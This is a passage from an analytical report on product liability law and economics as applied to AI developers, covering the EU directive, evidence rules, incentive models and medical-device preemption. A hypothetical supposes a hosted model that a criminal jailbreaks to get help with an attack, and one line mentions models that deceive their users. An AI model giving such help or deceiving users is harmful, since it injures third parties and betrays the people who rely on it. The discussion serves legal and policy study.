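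The directive leaves almost no room for a compliance defense. Under Article 10, courts presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury that occurred. Compliance is only one circumstance for the court to consider, much as in American law. Article 11 excuses the manufacturer only when obeying the law caused the defect. Articles 3 and 15 prevent national governments from adding less stringent rules or limiting liability, so a safe harbor like the one some Americans want for AI developers would conflict with the directive.

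The directive makes firms liable for harm caused by missing updates, but it does not require them to supply updates. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires them to supply security updates. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces the passage that describes the two laws as complementary.

### Which countries have acted

The directive takes effect through national laws, which governments have until 9 December 2026 to pass. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished doing so. Twelve more states had prepared drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, Nicolas reports, and the law takes effect on the deadline.

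Some states will be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). The Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a state acts, people injured there will mostly have to rely on its old law.

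Most states that have published laws or drafts have kept the defense for undiscoverable defects. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. The exception is Finland, whose draft continues a longstanding exclusion, so a claimant there could recover even for a danger that no expert could have found. Luxembourg also rejected the defense under the old rules and may continue to do so. Reed Smith adds that Hungary limits the defense for medicines and that Germany withholds it from genetically engineered products. Article 18 would also let a state withhold it from AI models if the measure were proportionate and served the public interest, but none of the exclusions in these surveys concerns AI.

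Finland and Sweden may also make technical cases easier to prove. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and would face "excessive difficulties" in proving it. Faegre Drinker notes that both countries' drafts drop the word "excessive".

### Does an improvement become evidence against the old product?

A firm that improves a product may worry that a plaintiff will use the improvement to show that the old version was unsafe. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly removes this worry. If, after an injury, a firm takes a measure that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.

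The rule still lets the plaintiff use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the firm disputes these points, proving who controlled the product or whether a precaution was feasible. Suppose a developer has an accident in December, adds a filter in January, and later tells the jury that no such filter could have worked. The plaintiff can then tell the jury about the filter. Courts try to keep the exception for contradicting witnesses narrow, because otherwise almost any testimony that a product was safe would let the evidence in.

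Timing matters more for products that change quickly, because Rule 407 covers only measures that a firm takes after the injury, as a 1997 amendment made clear. If a developer puts a better safeguard on its new model in July but leaves the old one alone, and the old one contributes to an injury in December, the rule does not keep the July safeguard from the jury. Many courts also admit post-accident tests and investigations, because the rule protects the repair and not the study that led to it. A developer's evaluation results could therefore be admissible even when its fix is not.

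The rule's drafters gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is weak proof of earlier fault. As an English judge put it in 1869, people were not foolish before merely because "the world gets wiser as it gets older". They also thought that admitting repairs as evidence would discourage firms from making them.

California's supreme court rejected the second reason in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The manufacturer had replaced an aluminum gearbox with one made of a stronger metal after an accident. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous part in thousands of vehicles, and risk thousands of lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a design change out of one case.

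Both sides rely mainly on reasoning about incentives, not on observations of firms. The California argument seems stronger for an AI model with millions of users, since each day the model stays unsafe exposes its developer to more lawsuits. It is weaker when injuries are rare but very large, because the developer may face one enormous lawsuit and no obvious stream of future ones. Regular updates may also make each update less damaging as evidence, since a jury will probably read less into a routine monthly revision than into a sudden redesign the week after an accident.

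In Europe, Article 7 prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists, but it does not bar the better product as evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant documents from the defendant. If the defendant refuses to disclose them, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Reed Smith warns that these documents may include advice from in-house lawyers, which is not privileged in many EU countries.

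### A hosted model and a better safeguard

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and hosts it on its own servers, where people use it over the internet. In July the developer learns of a safeguard that blocks a new type of jailbreak at little cost, but does not install it. In December a criminal uses that jailbreak to get the model's help with an attack that injures a stranger.

In an American court, much would depend on whether the developer resembled a seller or an operator. If the court saw the January release as a sale, it would ask whether the design was reasonable in January. Section 10's duty to warn would add little, even though the developer could easily contact its users. A warning would not have stopped the criminal or reached the stranger, who had no connection with the model. Only the safeguard would have helped, and courts have generally refused to require retrofits.

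The comparison with an operator is more convincing. The developer kept the model and ran the computation that helped the criminal in December. A court applying ordinary negligence law would then ask whether it was reasonable to run the model without the safeguard in December, when the developer had known about the safeguard for five months. Like the tug owner, the developer would be in a weak position, but it could still argue that the safeguard made the model less useful and that the criminal's act, rather than its own omission, caused the injury. American courts have not settled these points for AI.

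Under the EU directive, the comparison matters much less. The developer could still update the model in December, so a court could consider the whole period since January. If the missing safeguard was necessary to maintain safety, the developer could not argue that the defect arose after release. Nor could it easily argue that the danger was undiscoverable, because it had known about the jailbreak since July. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm, here the criminal's, would not reduce the developer's liability.

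The injured stranger would still have to prove a defect, and the existence of the better safeguard would not be enough. She could add that the jailbreak was widely known, that misuse was foreseeable, and that the public expects a hosted model to resist such jailbreaks. The developer might reply that its model had only supplied information. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that bad advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It is an open question whether an AI model's answer is more like a newspaper column or a software malfunction.

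The directive has no grace period for installing a safeguard. If the injury had happened in early August instead, an EU court deciding what safety people were entitled to expect would have to consider the short delay and the risk that a hasty update would itself cause harm.

The result could change again if users downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers. An American court would find it easier to treat the release as a completed sale. In Europe, the developer might still have control if it could supply an updated version, even though it could not make users install it. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that releases a downloadable model as part of its business could not count on the exemption.

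## What does economic theory predict a firm will do once the defense protects it?

Economic theory predicts that a firm with a complete defense will adopt whatever technique earns the defense and then stop improving safety, unless something other than liability gives it a reason to continue. How much this matters depends on how much of the harm the firm would have paid for without the defense. If it would have paid for very little, the same reasoning predicts that the defense will improve safety.

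Both effects can be calculated in an invented example. Without precautions, an AI developer's model causes expected harm of $100 million a year. (Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.) Technique A costs $10 million a year and cuts the expected harm to $40 million. Technique B, which is newer, costs $18 million in total and cuts it to $15 million. The developer knows these figures and wants to pay the lowest combined amount for precautions and damages.

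### What the developer pays under each rule

Under pure strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm its model causes, however careful it was. With A it expects to pay $50 million, of which $40 million is damages. With B it expects to pay $33 million, so it adopts B. In the notation of *Products Liability* (Geistfeld 1997), the firm chooses the safety spending *s* that minimizes *s* + *r*(*s*)*L*, where *r*(*s*) is the probability of an injury and *L* is the loss it causes. Society bears the same total, so the firm's cheapest choice is also the best one for society.

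If using A gives a firm a complete defense, the developer stays with A because it costs $10 million a year instead of $18 million. That saves the developer $8 million a year, but the people its model injures suffer another $25 million of harm, so each year of delay costs society a net $17 million.

Negligence falls between these two. Let *q* be the probability that a court will hold the developer liable for not having B, and assume that a developer with B is never liable. Staying with A then costs $10 million plus *q* times $40 million, so the developer switches to B once *q* exceeds 0.2. If damages cover only the $25 million of harm that B would have prevented, the developer switches once *q* exceeds 0.32.

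| Rule | Cost with A ($m) | Cost with B ($m) | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 50 | 33 | B |
| Complete defense for A | 10 | 18 | A |
| Negligence, damages for all remaining harm | 10 + 40*q* | 18 | B if *q* is above 0.2 |
| Negligence, damages only for preventable harm | 10 + 25*q* | 18 | B if *q* is above 0.32 |

The higher threshold is closer to legal principle, because a plaintiff must show that the carelessness caused the injury. But a court often can't tell which victims B would have saved. B would have prevented $25 million of the remaining $40 million in harm, or 62.5 percent. A court that relied on those odds alone could find that B would more likely than not have prevented each injury and rule for every plaintiff, which would bring the threshold back to 0.2.

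*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) cites a 1986 model by Craswell and Calfee in which uncertainty about the standard of care courts will require makes negligence resemble strict liability. In the example, a developer that faces a high *q* behaves as if it were strictly liable, although no statute or court has told it to adopt B.

*q* combines several probabilities. If there is a 60 percent chance that the victims sue and refuse a cheap settlement, a 70 percent chance that the judge admits their expert, and a 60 percent chance that the jury then finds the developer careless, *q* is about 0.25. The developer would then switch under the lower threshold but not the higher one. As rivals adopt B, *q* should rise, because a plaintiff can point to them, as the cargo owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

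A partial defense works by lowering *q*, so its effect depends on where *q* started. The developer still adopts B if a rebuttable presumption cuts *q* from 0.6 to 0.4, but not if it cuts *q* from 0.35 to 0.15. A weak defense can therefore freeze a technique if ordinary liability was barely strong enough to make firms adopt it.

The calculation leaves out the extra sales that B might bring in. If they came to just over $8 million a year, even a fully protected developer would adopt B. Daughety and Reinganum describe an idealized market in which firms take the right amount of care without any liability, because buyers can see how careful each firm is and will pay more for a safer product. In such a market, a complete defense would do no damage and would save legal costs. But their survey excludes harm to people who are not customers and so have no chance to pay more for safety, such as a stranger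 whom a criminal injures with a model's help.

Geistfeld is also skeptical that customers notice safety. If an unsafe product doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, its users could take a very long time to learn this from experience. Publicity may give firms a stronger incentive to make products safe. Geistfeld reviews several studies in which news of a product liability suit or a recall reduced a firm's share value by more than the suit or recall itself cost. A defense against liability leaves that incentive mostly intact, although it may reduce the number of lawsuits and therefore the news coverage.

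### Comparing a firm with its rivals

The developer's costs change again if the court judges it by what other firms do. Boyd and Ingberman (1997), in *Should "Relative Safety" Be a Test of Product Liability?*, found that in general the customary-practice version of this test leads to too little safety and the technological-advancement version leads to too much spending on it.

Geistfeld explains that if following customary practice settles the case, every firm that does what the others do is immune, so the custom will be whatever precautions the market would have produced without liability. Those precautions will be too weak if customers underestimate the danger. Suppose every developer uses A. None is liable, and the first to adopt B would raise its own costs by $8 million without saving anything in damages. If no developer took any precautions, none would be liable either, and even A would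 not be worth buying.

Under the technological-advancement test as Geistfeld describes it, a product is defective whenever a safer one is on the market. Suppose a rival sells a model with an elaborate version of B that costs $30 million and leaves $14 million of harm. A developer with ordinary B is now liable for all its remaining harm, so it expects to pay $33 million: $18 million for B and $15 million in liability. It will copy the rival instead, because it would then pay $30 million and owe nothing for the remaining harm. Society's total cost rises from $33 million to $44 million, because the developer spends another $12 million to prevent $1 million of harm. The test rewards this spending because a firm that matches the safest product escapes all liability, including liability for the $14 million of harm that the elaborate version doesn't prevent.

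Boyd and Ingberman conclude that courts can reduce both problems by not treating the comparison as conclusive. If a developer without the elaborate version has only some chance of losing in court, the elaborate version is worth buying only when that chance exceeds 80 percent. If a jury may decide that the whole industry is careless, a developer that follows custom again weighs *q* against the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.32. The American rule that compliance is only evidence thus has some support in economic theory.

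Their other suggestion is to let courts refer to government or other external standards. If a standard required B, a developer using A could no longer excuse itself by saying it had followed the industry, and a developer with B would have a reason not to buy the elaborate version. But this works only if the standard is roughly right, because one that still named A would support the lagging custom.

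An earlier working paper, Boyd and Ingberman's *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?* (1995), was more favorable to the technological-advancement test. It found that the test improves safety and welfare in a broad set of situations when consumers know too little about a product's risks. The two results are compatible because a test can lead to overspending and still do better than the alternatives.

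Both tests assume that a court can tell which of two products is safer. It could compare two ladders by having them loaded until they break. But if one AI model resists jailbreaks better and another is less likely to deceive its user, there may be no agreed ranking, and the evaluation methods that would produce a ranking are changing.

### Does reliance on custom penalize inventors?

So far the developer with B has avoided liability. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that in practice the firm with the newer technique is more likely to pay damages. In their view, courts' reliance on custom taxes innovators and subsidizes firms that copy conventional technology.

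Parchomovsky and Stein's main example is a physician named Jane, who invents a new way to stabilize the heads of patients with back injuries. Her method permanently injures 2 percent of patients, while the customary method injures 5 percent and costs the same. Among 1,000 patients, Jane's method would cause 20 injuries instead of 50. But doctors who use the customary method may successfully defend all 50 claims, while doctors who use Jane's may have to pay for all 20 injuries. Parchomovsky and Stein conclude that inventors like Jane may often not bother to innovate.

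They add that the rules of evidence make this worse. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer carelessness when an unusual accident involves something that only the defendant controlled, and conventional precautions help a defendant avoid the inference. Many state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, and the evidence for a new method is likely to fall outside it.

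In the A-and-B example, the worst defense would cover only A. A developer using A would pay $10 million. A developer using B, the safer technique, would pay $18 million plus damages for the remaining $15 million of harm, or $23 million more. If the defense covered A "or anything safer", the difference would shrink to $8 million, because the developer using B would no longer owe damages. But a developer that stayed with A still wouldn't pay for the harm A causes.

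Parchomovsky and Stein think tort law most discourages small improvements that need expensive research, and they expect large improvements to survive. They predict that some inventors will finish their research, which exposes them to no liability, and then decline to sell the result. Others will keep to small refinements of conventional methods. The two authors propose either ending the special status of custom or giving innovations the same status. They argue that the benefits of relying on custom can't exceed the total value of tort suits, whereas the value of innovation is virtually limitless. This argument is weak because it counts the value of all innovation, and the custom rules may prevent only a little of it.

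Their account of the law also seems too strong for most industries today. They write that courts presume a firm negligent if it departs from custom, but Hurwitz and Lu's survey found that noncompliance with a standard is rarely enough by itself to establish negligence. Jane could also defend herself by showing that each patient was safer with her method. That defense might still fail, because the injury might be of a kind that only the new method causes, and the jury would be looking at the injured person.

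In *Tort vs. Technology*, Henderson takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that tort law leaves a good deal of room for innovation. He is answering critics such as Peter Huber, who blamed American liability law for holding back business. Outside product liability, courts mostly judge new technology by negligence instead of strict liability, and they don't use knowledge gained by the time of trial to decide whether the innovator was careless. In product liability, they refuse to condemn whole categories of products, even risky ones such as trampolines. Innovators can therefore usually avoid ruinous liability for dangers nobody could have known about.

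Henderson describes the legal rules but does not measure their effects, relying instead on what the article calls "common sense". The article also addresses a different complaint. Henderson shows that the law seldom ruins a firm for introducing something new, while Parchomovsky and Stein compare the innovator with a competitor who introduces nothing. Both could be right, but the comparison with the competitor matters more for safety techniques, because a developer choosing between A and B has already put its model on the market.

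Henderson borrows the business scholar Clayton Christensen's distinction between sustaining innovation, which improves an existing technology, and disruptive innovation, which replaces it. A faster laser printer is a sustaining innovation, while ink-jet printers were disruptive because they replaced laser printers for many home users. Technique B is a sustaining innovation if it adds a better filter to an existing model. But if technique A could not be applied to a new kind of model, that model's developer could not qualify for a defense that named A, however safe the model was.

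Older evidence suggests that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. Geistfeld cites a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at the largest public companies in the United States. Over half said their companies had added safety features because of liability, and over half had increased research spending for the same reason, but about 20 percent had chosen not to introduce new products. Viscusi and Moore similarly found, in econometric work, that liability strengthens safety incentives up to a point, beyond which it makes new products unprofitable and reduces innovation. Ten industry groups were at or near that point in the mid-1980s. In an industry past that point, a defense could increase innovation overall and still weaken the incentive to make products safer.

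### Costs that a court cannot check

All these calculations assume that everyone knows what B costs. In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) find that firms may adopt a new technology too little or too much when a court cannot verify the cost of adopting it.

Suppose that moving from A to B costs one developer $8 million, as before, but costs another $30 million because it would have to rebuild its model. B prevents $25 million of harm, so only the first developer should switch. Both will say in court that switching was too expensive, and the court can't tell which is right.

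If the court accepts A as sufficient, neither developer switches. If it insists on B and awards damages for all the remaining harm, both switch. The second developer would rather pay $40 million for B than $50 million for A and the damages, even though B is the wasteful choice for it. Under strict liability, each developer compares its own extra cost with the $25 million and chooses correctly, even if the court knows nothing about costs. A working-paper version of Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) therefore recommends strict liability when the injurer is the one who can adopt the harm-reducing technology, and negligence when the victim can.

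One proposal for courts that apply negligence anyway is to make the required level of care depend on which technology the firm uses. The court would deliberately set that level higher or lower than it otherwise should, depending on whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm. This would make adoption more or less attractive without requiring the court to examine what adoption costs.

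The working paper also argues that the standard should rest mainly on the safety a firm achieves and less on what it spends. If a defense required developers to spend $10 million on safety, a developer that found a way to achieve A's results for $4 million would gain nothing. If the defense required those results instead, the developer would save $6 million. A rule based on results therefore gives even a protected firm a reason to do research, though mainly into reaching the same level of safety more cheaply.

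A defense can misdirect research as well as reduce it. In *Led on the Wrong Track?*, a theoretical note on pollution, Endres and Friehe show that firms choose the socially best kind of technical change under strict liability but may choose the wrong kind under negligence. Suppose a developer can fund only one research project. One would make A cheaper by $5 million a year, and the other would make B possible. Under a complete defense for A, the developer chooses to make A cheaper because B is worth nothing to it, even though society would have gained $17 million a year from B. An outsider would see the firm doing plenty of research even though its safety level had stopped improving.

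### Sharing a discovery, or avoiding it

The defense reduces the reward for inventing B as well as the reason to adopt it, because a developer that invents B can license it to rivals, and they will pay less for it if the defense protects A. Under strict liability, a rival that uses A would save $17 million a year by switching to B, so it would pay up to that amount for a license. Under negligence with *q* at 0.3 and damages for all the remaining harm, the rival's costs are $22 million with A and $18 million with B, so it would pay at most $4 million. Under a complete defense for A, it would pay nothing.

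*Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) similarly finds, in a formal model of polluting firms, that incentives to share better technology are right under strict liability and too weak under negligence. This result assumes that the technology makes every level of cleanup cheaper. If it makes modest cleanup cheaper but thorough cleanup more expensive, negligence may do better.

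Even strict liability gives firms too little incentive to do research if other firms can learn from it for free. Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014), in *It's All in the Mix!*, model two firms, each of which benefits from its own research plus a fraction of the other's. A strictly liable firm ignores the other's benefit and does too little research. A research subsidy equal to that benefit corrects this. If the government can't tell which firm does research more efficiently and has to treat them alike, only a rule that combines a pollution limit with a technology standard can produce the ideal result, though it doesn't always do so. The model assumes that the firms don't compete for customers, which is far from true of AI developers.

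Competition gives an inventor another reason to share. Suppose the inventor can run B for $12 million, while its rivals would need $18 million. If the standard that earns the defense moves from A to B, the inventor's costs rise by $2 million and each rival's rise by $8 million. The inventor may therefore publish B and lobby for the stricter standard. Under a technological-advancement test it might not have to lobby, because selling a safer model would itself make its rivals' models defective. This could keep the standard improving when most protected firms would prefer no change. But the inventor would have the same reason to promote its own technique over someone else's better one.

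A firm with no such cost advantage has the opposite incentive. Suppose B is unknown and *q* is only 0.1, so that a developer using A expects to pay $14 million a year, including damages. If the developer discovers B and publishes it, *q* might rise to 0.5, and the developer would then have to adopt B at $18 million, which is $4 million a year more. Keeping the discovery secret is risky because a plaintiff may obtain the research records, so the developer may be safest not looking for B at all. If a $2 million project had a one-in-four chance of finding B, a strictly liable developer would go ahead, because the expected saving in the first year alone is $4.25 million. A developer facing negligence liability would expect to lose money even if somebody else paid for the project.

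A complete defense tied to a dated standard removes this reason for secrecy. A developer protected by A can publish B without paying more, because no court will hold the discovery against it. It keeps using A in its own model, but other firms and future standards could benefit from B. With a current-version clause, the developer would have to worry that publishing B will lead the next edition to require it. Defenses that do more to make firms adopt new techniques may therefore discourage firms from revealing them.

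Standards can also spread knowledge that firms would not have obtained by themselves. Feess and Wohlschlegel (2006), in *Liability and information transmission*, show that negligence can outperform strict liability when the court and some firms know less about expected accident costs than other firms do, because the standard of care can pass on what the better-informed firms know. A small developer that had never measured its model's risks could learn from a standard that A was worth $10 million, whereas under strict liability it would have to work that out alone. This is a good argument for having standards, but a standard can spread knowledge without giving complete immunity to those who follow it.

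### Firms that would not pay for most of the harm

Strict liability led the developer to adopt B because it expected to pay for all the harm. Often a developer would expect to pay for less, because victims may never learn that a model contributed to their injuries or may be unable to prove it. Let *t* be the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. Without a defense, taking no precautions costs it 100*t* (in millions of dollars), A costs 10 + 40*t*, and B costs 18 + 15*t*. With a complete defense for developers that use A, the cost of A falls to 10.

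| Share of harm the developer expects to pay for | Choice under strict liability | Choice with a complete defense for A | Effect of the defense on society, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No precautions | No precautions | None |
| 10% to about 17% | No precautions | A | Saves $50 million |
| About 17% to 32% | A | A | None |
| Above 32% | B | A | Costs $17 million |

The table shows that either prediction about best-practice defenses can be right, depending on how much of the harm a developer expects to pay for. A developer that expects to pay for 15 percent will not spend $10 million on A to reduce its damages from $15 million to $6 million. It will spend the money if A eliminates the damages altogether, so the defense improves its safety. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm would have adopted B without the defense, but adopts only A with it. If a developer expects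 to pay for less than a tenth, its expected damages are less than the $10 million cost of A, so it will not adopt A even in exchange for a complete defense.

With these invented figures, the gain from one developer moving from no precautions to A offsets the loss from almost three developers that stay at A because of the defense. This tradeoff gets worse as techniques improve. If a later technique reduced the total cost of precautions and harm from $33 million to $20 million, each developer still using A would cost society an extra $30 million a year, up from $17 million.

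Bankruptcy has much the same effect as untraced harm. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes firms that cannot pay for a major accident and can file for bankruptcy when one occurs. Such firms are unlikely to choose the right level of care or scale of operation. Suppose the $100 million of expected harm comes from a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 billion disaster. Technique A reduces the chance to 0.4 percent and B reduces it to 0.15 percent. A developer worth $2 billion can pay for at most a fifth of the damage. Its expected cost is $20 million with no precautions, $18 million with A and $21 million with B, so it chooses A even under strict liability. Only a developer worth more than $3.2 billion would choose B.

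The same developer could thus be in different rows of the table for different dangers. A large developer could pay for a single injury, so *t* would depend on whether the victim can trace the injury to the model. For a catastrophe, tracing might be easy, and the developer's wealth would limit *t*. A defense against liability for catastrophes may then change the developer's behavior less than a defense against liability for ordinary injuries, because the threat of liability for catastrophes was already influencing its behavior less.

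Courts could offset untraced harm by awarding larger damages. If victims traced only a fifth of the harm to the firm, damages five times as large would restore its full incentive to prevent harm. But American courts rarely award punitive damages against firms that complied with applicable standards, and larger awards wouldn't add to the incentive of a firm that can't pay the original damages.

The effect on research is less predictable. In another model of pollution control, Endres and Friehe (2011) find that firms may do too much research when they pay for less than the full harm and too little when they pay for more. The outcome depends on how the new technology changes the cost of reducing pollution. Less liability therefore does not reduce safety research in every model, though it does in the A-and-B example.

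Firms can also limit how much they stand to lose by moving risky work into a separate business with few assets. Geistfeld points out that a company has a reason to do this when it suspects a product may cause widespread, long-term injury. One study found that the growth of liability appeared to have increased the number of small corporations in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. For this to protect a parent company, it has to separate the work early in research and development, which makes the research more expensive. A complete defense would remove the reason to separate the work for any harm it covered.

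## What happened to medical devices when federal approval blocked lawsuits?

American law protects the makers of some medical devices from most injury lawsuits, depending on how the Food and Drug Administration let the device onto the market. Because the protection is nearly complete and the devices keep changing, they offer a test of the prediction that a fully protected firm will stop improving its product.

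The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval. The manufacturer sends the FDA its safety studies, a full description of the design and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The agency approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Moderate-risk devices, such as X-ray machines, usually go through a lighter process called clearance, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* counted 310 approved devices and 28,246 cleared ones between 2008 and 2017, so the strong protection covers only about 1 percent of these devices.

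### Why approval blocks a lawsuit and clearance does not

A 1976 statute bars states from imposing any safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a patient can still sue over a cleared device, because the FDA had compared the pacemaker in that case with older models but had not set safety requirements specific to it.

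In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, twelve years later, the Court ruled 8–1 for the maker of an approved balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery. The FDA approves each device individually, and the maker must then build it with almost no departures from the approved specifications. A verdict that the device should have been safer would add a state requirement to the federal ones. The Congressional Research Service's report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists the claims the ruling blocks, including strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labeling. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking FDA rules, for instance by departing from a device's approved design.

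In the Court's opinion, Scalia (2008) argued that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients it helped. He also read the statute as giving patients who might go without new devices priority over those injured by approved ones. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but found no evidence that Congress had thought lawsuits were holding devices back.

Approval thus resembles a dated standard with the strongest form of protection.

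### The defibrillator that Medtronic had already redesigned

The clearest case of an outdated design keeping its protection is Medtronic's Marquis 7230 defibrillator. The FDA approved the device in December 2002, according to *Blunt v. Medtronic, Inc.*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court opinion (Roggensack, 2009). Medtronic's laboratory tests then showed that the battery could short-circuit and drain rapidly, which could kill the patient. The company designed three changes to address the problem, and the FDA approved them on October 23, 2003.

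Medtronic also kept selling the original version. In May 2004, seven months after the FDA had approved the redesign, a surgeon implanted an original Marquis 7230 in Joseph Blunt. Medtronic told physicians about the battery in February 2005. Less than ten days after his physician received the notice, Blunt had a second operation to remove the device, which had never malfunctioned. He and his wife sued over the second operation.

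The court held that federal law preempted the Blunts' claims. The Blunts argued that approval of the redesign had replaced approval of the original, but the court found nothing in the statute to support this. The original approval stands until the FDA withdraws it or orders a recall. The Blunts also argued that no federal law "required" Medtronic to sell the original, because the company could sell the redesign instead. The court replied that the federal requirement is the specification a device must meet, not an obligation to sell it.

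One of the court's reasons shows why it would be difficult to end a device version's protection whenever the FDA approves the next one. Manufacturers need FDA permission, called a supplement, even for some changes to an approved device's label, packaging or factory. The defibrillator had gone through about 75 supplements. Under such a rule, a company could lose its immunity for thousands of devices by changing a label.

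Justice Ann Walsh Bradley accepted that *Riegel* decided the case but objected to the consequences. She wrote that preemption should not be used "to allow for the normal standard of care to be substandard care." The chief justice joined her opinion.

Without preemption, Medtronic would have been in a worse position than the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, since the safer alternative was its own product and already had federal approval. But while the case shows that the law allowed the sale of an outdated version, it doesn't show that legal protection caused the sale. The opinion does not explain why Medtronic kept selling the original. The battery problem affected roughly one device in 10,000 and had never appeared outside controlled tests, so a jury might have found the decision to keep selling it reasonable. The sale also came almost four years before *Riegel*. Most federal appeals courts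 that had considered the question already favored preemption, so Medtronic could expect protection but could not be certain of it.

The prospect of protection also did not stop Medtronic from finding the flaw, designing a remedy and applying for approval. The remedy already existed, but it was not adopted soon enough to help Blunt. A developer that invents a better safeguard and installs it only in its newest model would be in a similar position to Medtronic.

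The redesigned version had the same protection as the original. Bexis (2009), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, noted that courts generally give supplements the same preemptive effect as original approvals. A manufacturer therefore keeps its immunity when it improves a device, provided it gets permission first. This avoids the penalty that Parchomovsky and Stein feared for innovators, but it also means the safer version saves the manufacturer nothing in damages.

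### Do approved devices stop changing?

Devices keep changing after they are approved, so immunity doesn't stop all change. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices via original and supplement premarket approval pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) reviewed every approval of a pacemaker, implanted defibrillator or similar heart device from 1979 to 2012. The FDA had approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements for each original. About 37 percent of the supplements changed the device's design. A typical approval stayed active through successive supplements for 15 years.

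The rate was stable at about 2.6 supplements per approval per year, excluding manufacturing changes that did not affect the design. The data run for almost five years after *Riegel*, so they would probably show a sudden halt in 2008 but might not show a modest slowdown. The study also has no comparison group of similar unprotected devices, so it can't show how many improvements manufacturers would have made if patients could sue.

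The number of supplements is also a poor measure of safety. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, followed 373 devices of all kinds that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. They accumulated 10,776 supplements by the end of 2021. Two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes such as sterilization, and only 15 percent, about four per device, changed the design or components.

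The devices that changed more often also had more recalls. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall and a 32 percent higher risk of the most serious class of recall. Dubin and colleagues warn that their study cannot establish causation, since a widely used device may attract both more modifications and more recalls. Manufacturers may also modify a device because it has problems. But some modifications have done harm. Two brands of defibrillator lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart, reached patients through supplements to approvals from the mid-1990s. Their makers recalled them in 2007 and 2011, after doctors had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of people and investigators had linked them to several deaths.

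The FDA often allows such changes without new clinical evidence. Rome and colleagues examined a type of supplement that often involves major design changes and found that only 15 of the 64 approved from 2010 to 2012 included new clinical data. A rule that rewarded firms just for updating could therefore encourage hasty or harmful updates. An AI developer's new filter might similarly block one kind of attack but make the model refuse legitimate medical questions, so a defense would need to require evidence that the update worked.

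### Lawsuits delay new products, but the products may be safer

Supporters of immunity predict that exposure to lawsuits suppresses innovation. Economists have tested this more thoroughly on medical devices than on most products. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They matched the companies' applications for new products with large groups of lawsuits that federal courts had consolidated before one judge. The lawsuits involved 16 of the companies but only 28 of about 2,100 product categories.

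In the affected categories, a company filed at least one application in about 37 percent of the years without active litigation. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that figure fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Other companies selling the same type of device slowed down too, by about half as much. The rate of new products recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. The companies' other product categories and their patenting did not slow down.

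The timing of the decline offers some evidence that companies hold back improvements for fear that plaintiffs will use them in court. The decline began quickly, stayed roughly constant whether the litigation was long or short, and ended only after the litigation did. If companies had only needed time to develop safer devices, some would probably have introduced them before the longer cases ended. People in the industry also told Galasso and Luo that they worried about redesigns being used as evidence. California's supreme court had thought such worries were unlikely to affect a mass producer, and these results count somewhat against that view. But they do not show that any particular company withheld a safety improvement, because most of the analysis counts new products of every kind.

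The devices that companies did introduce seem to have become safer. Devices introduced during the litigation had fewer reports of injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The improvement was even greater for devices introduced after the litigation. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so some of the decline in reports could reflect lower sales or doctors choosing other devices for their sickest patients. Patents provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on usage. A larger share of the patents companies filed during the litigation mentioned safety or technical problems in their titles or abstracts, although the share returned to normal afterward.

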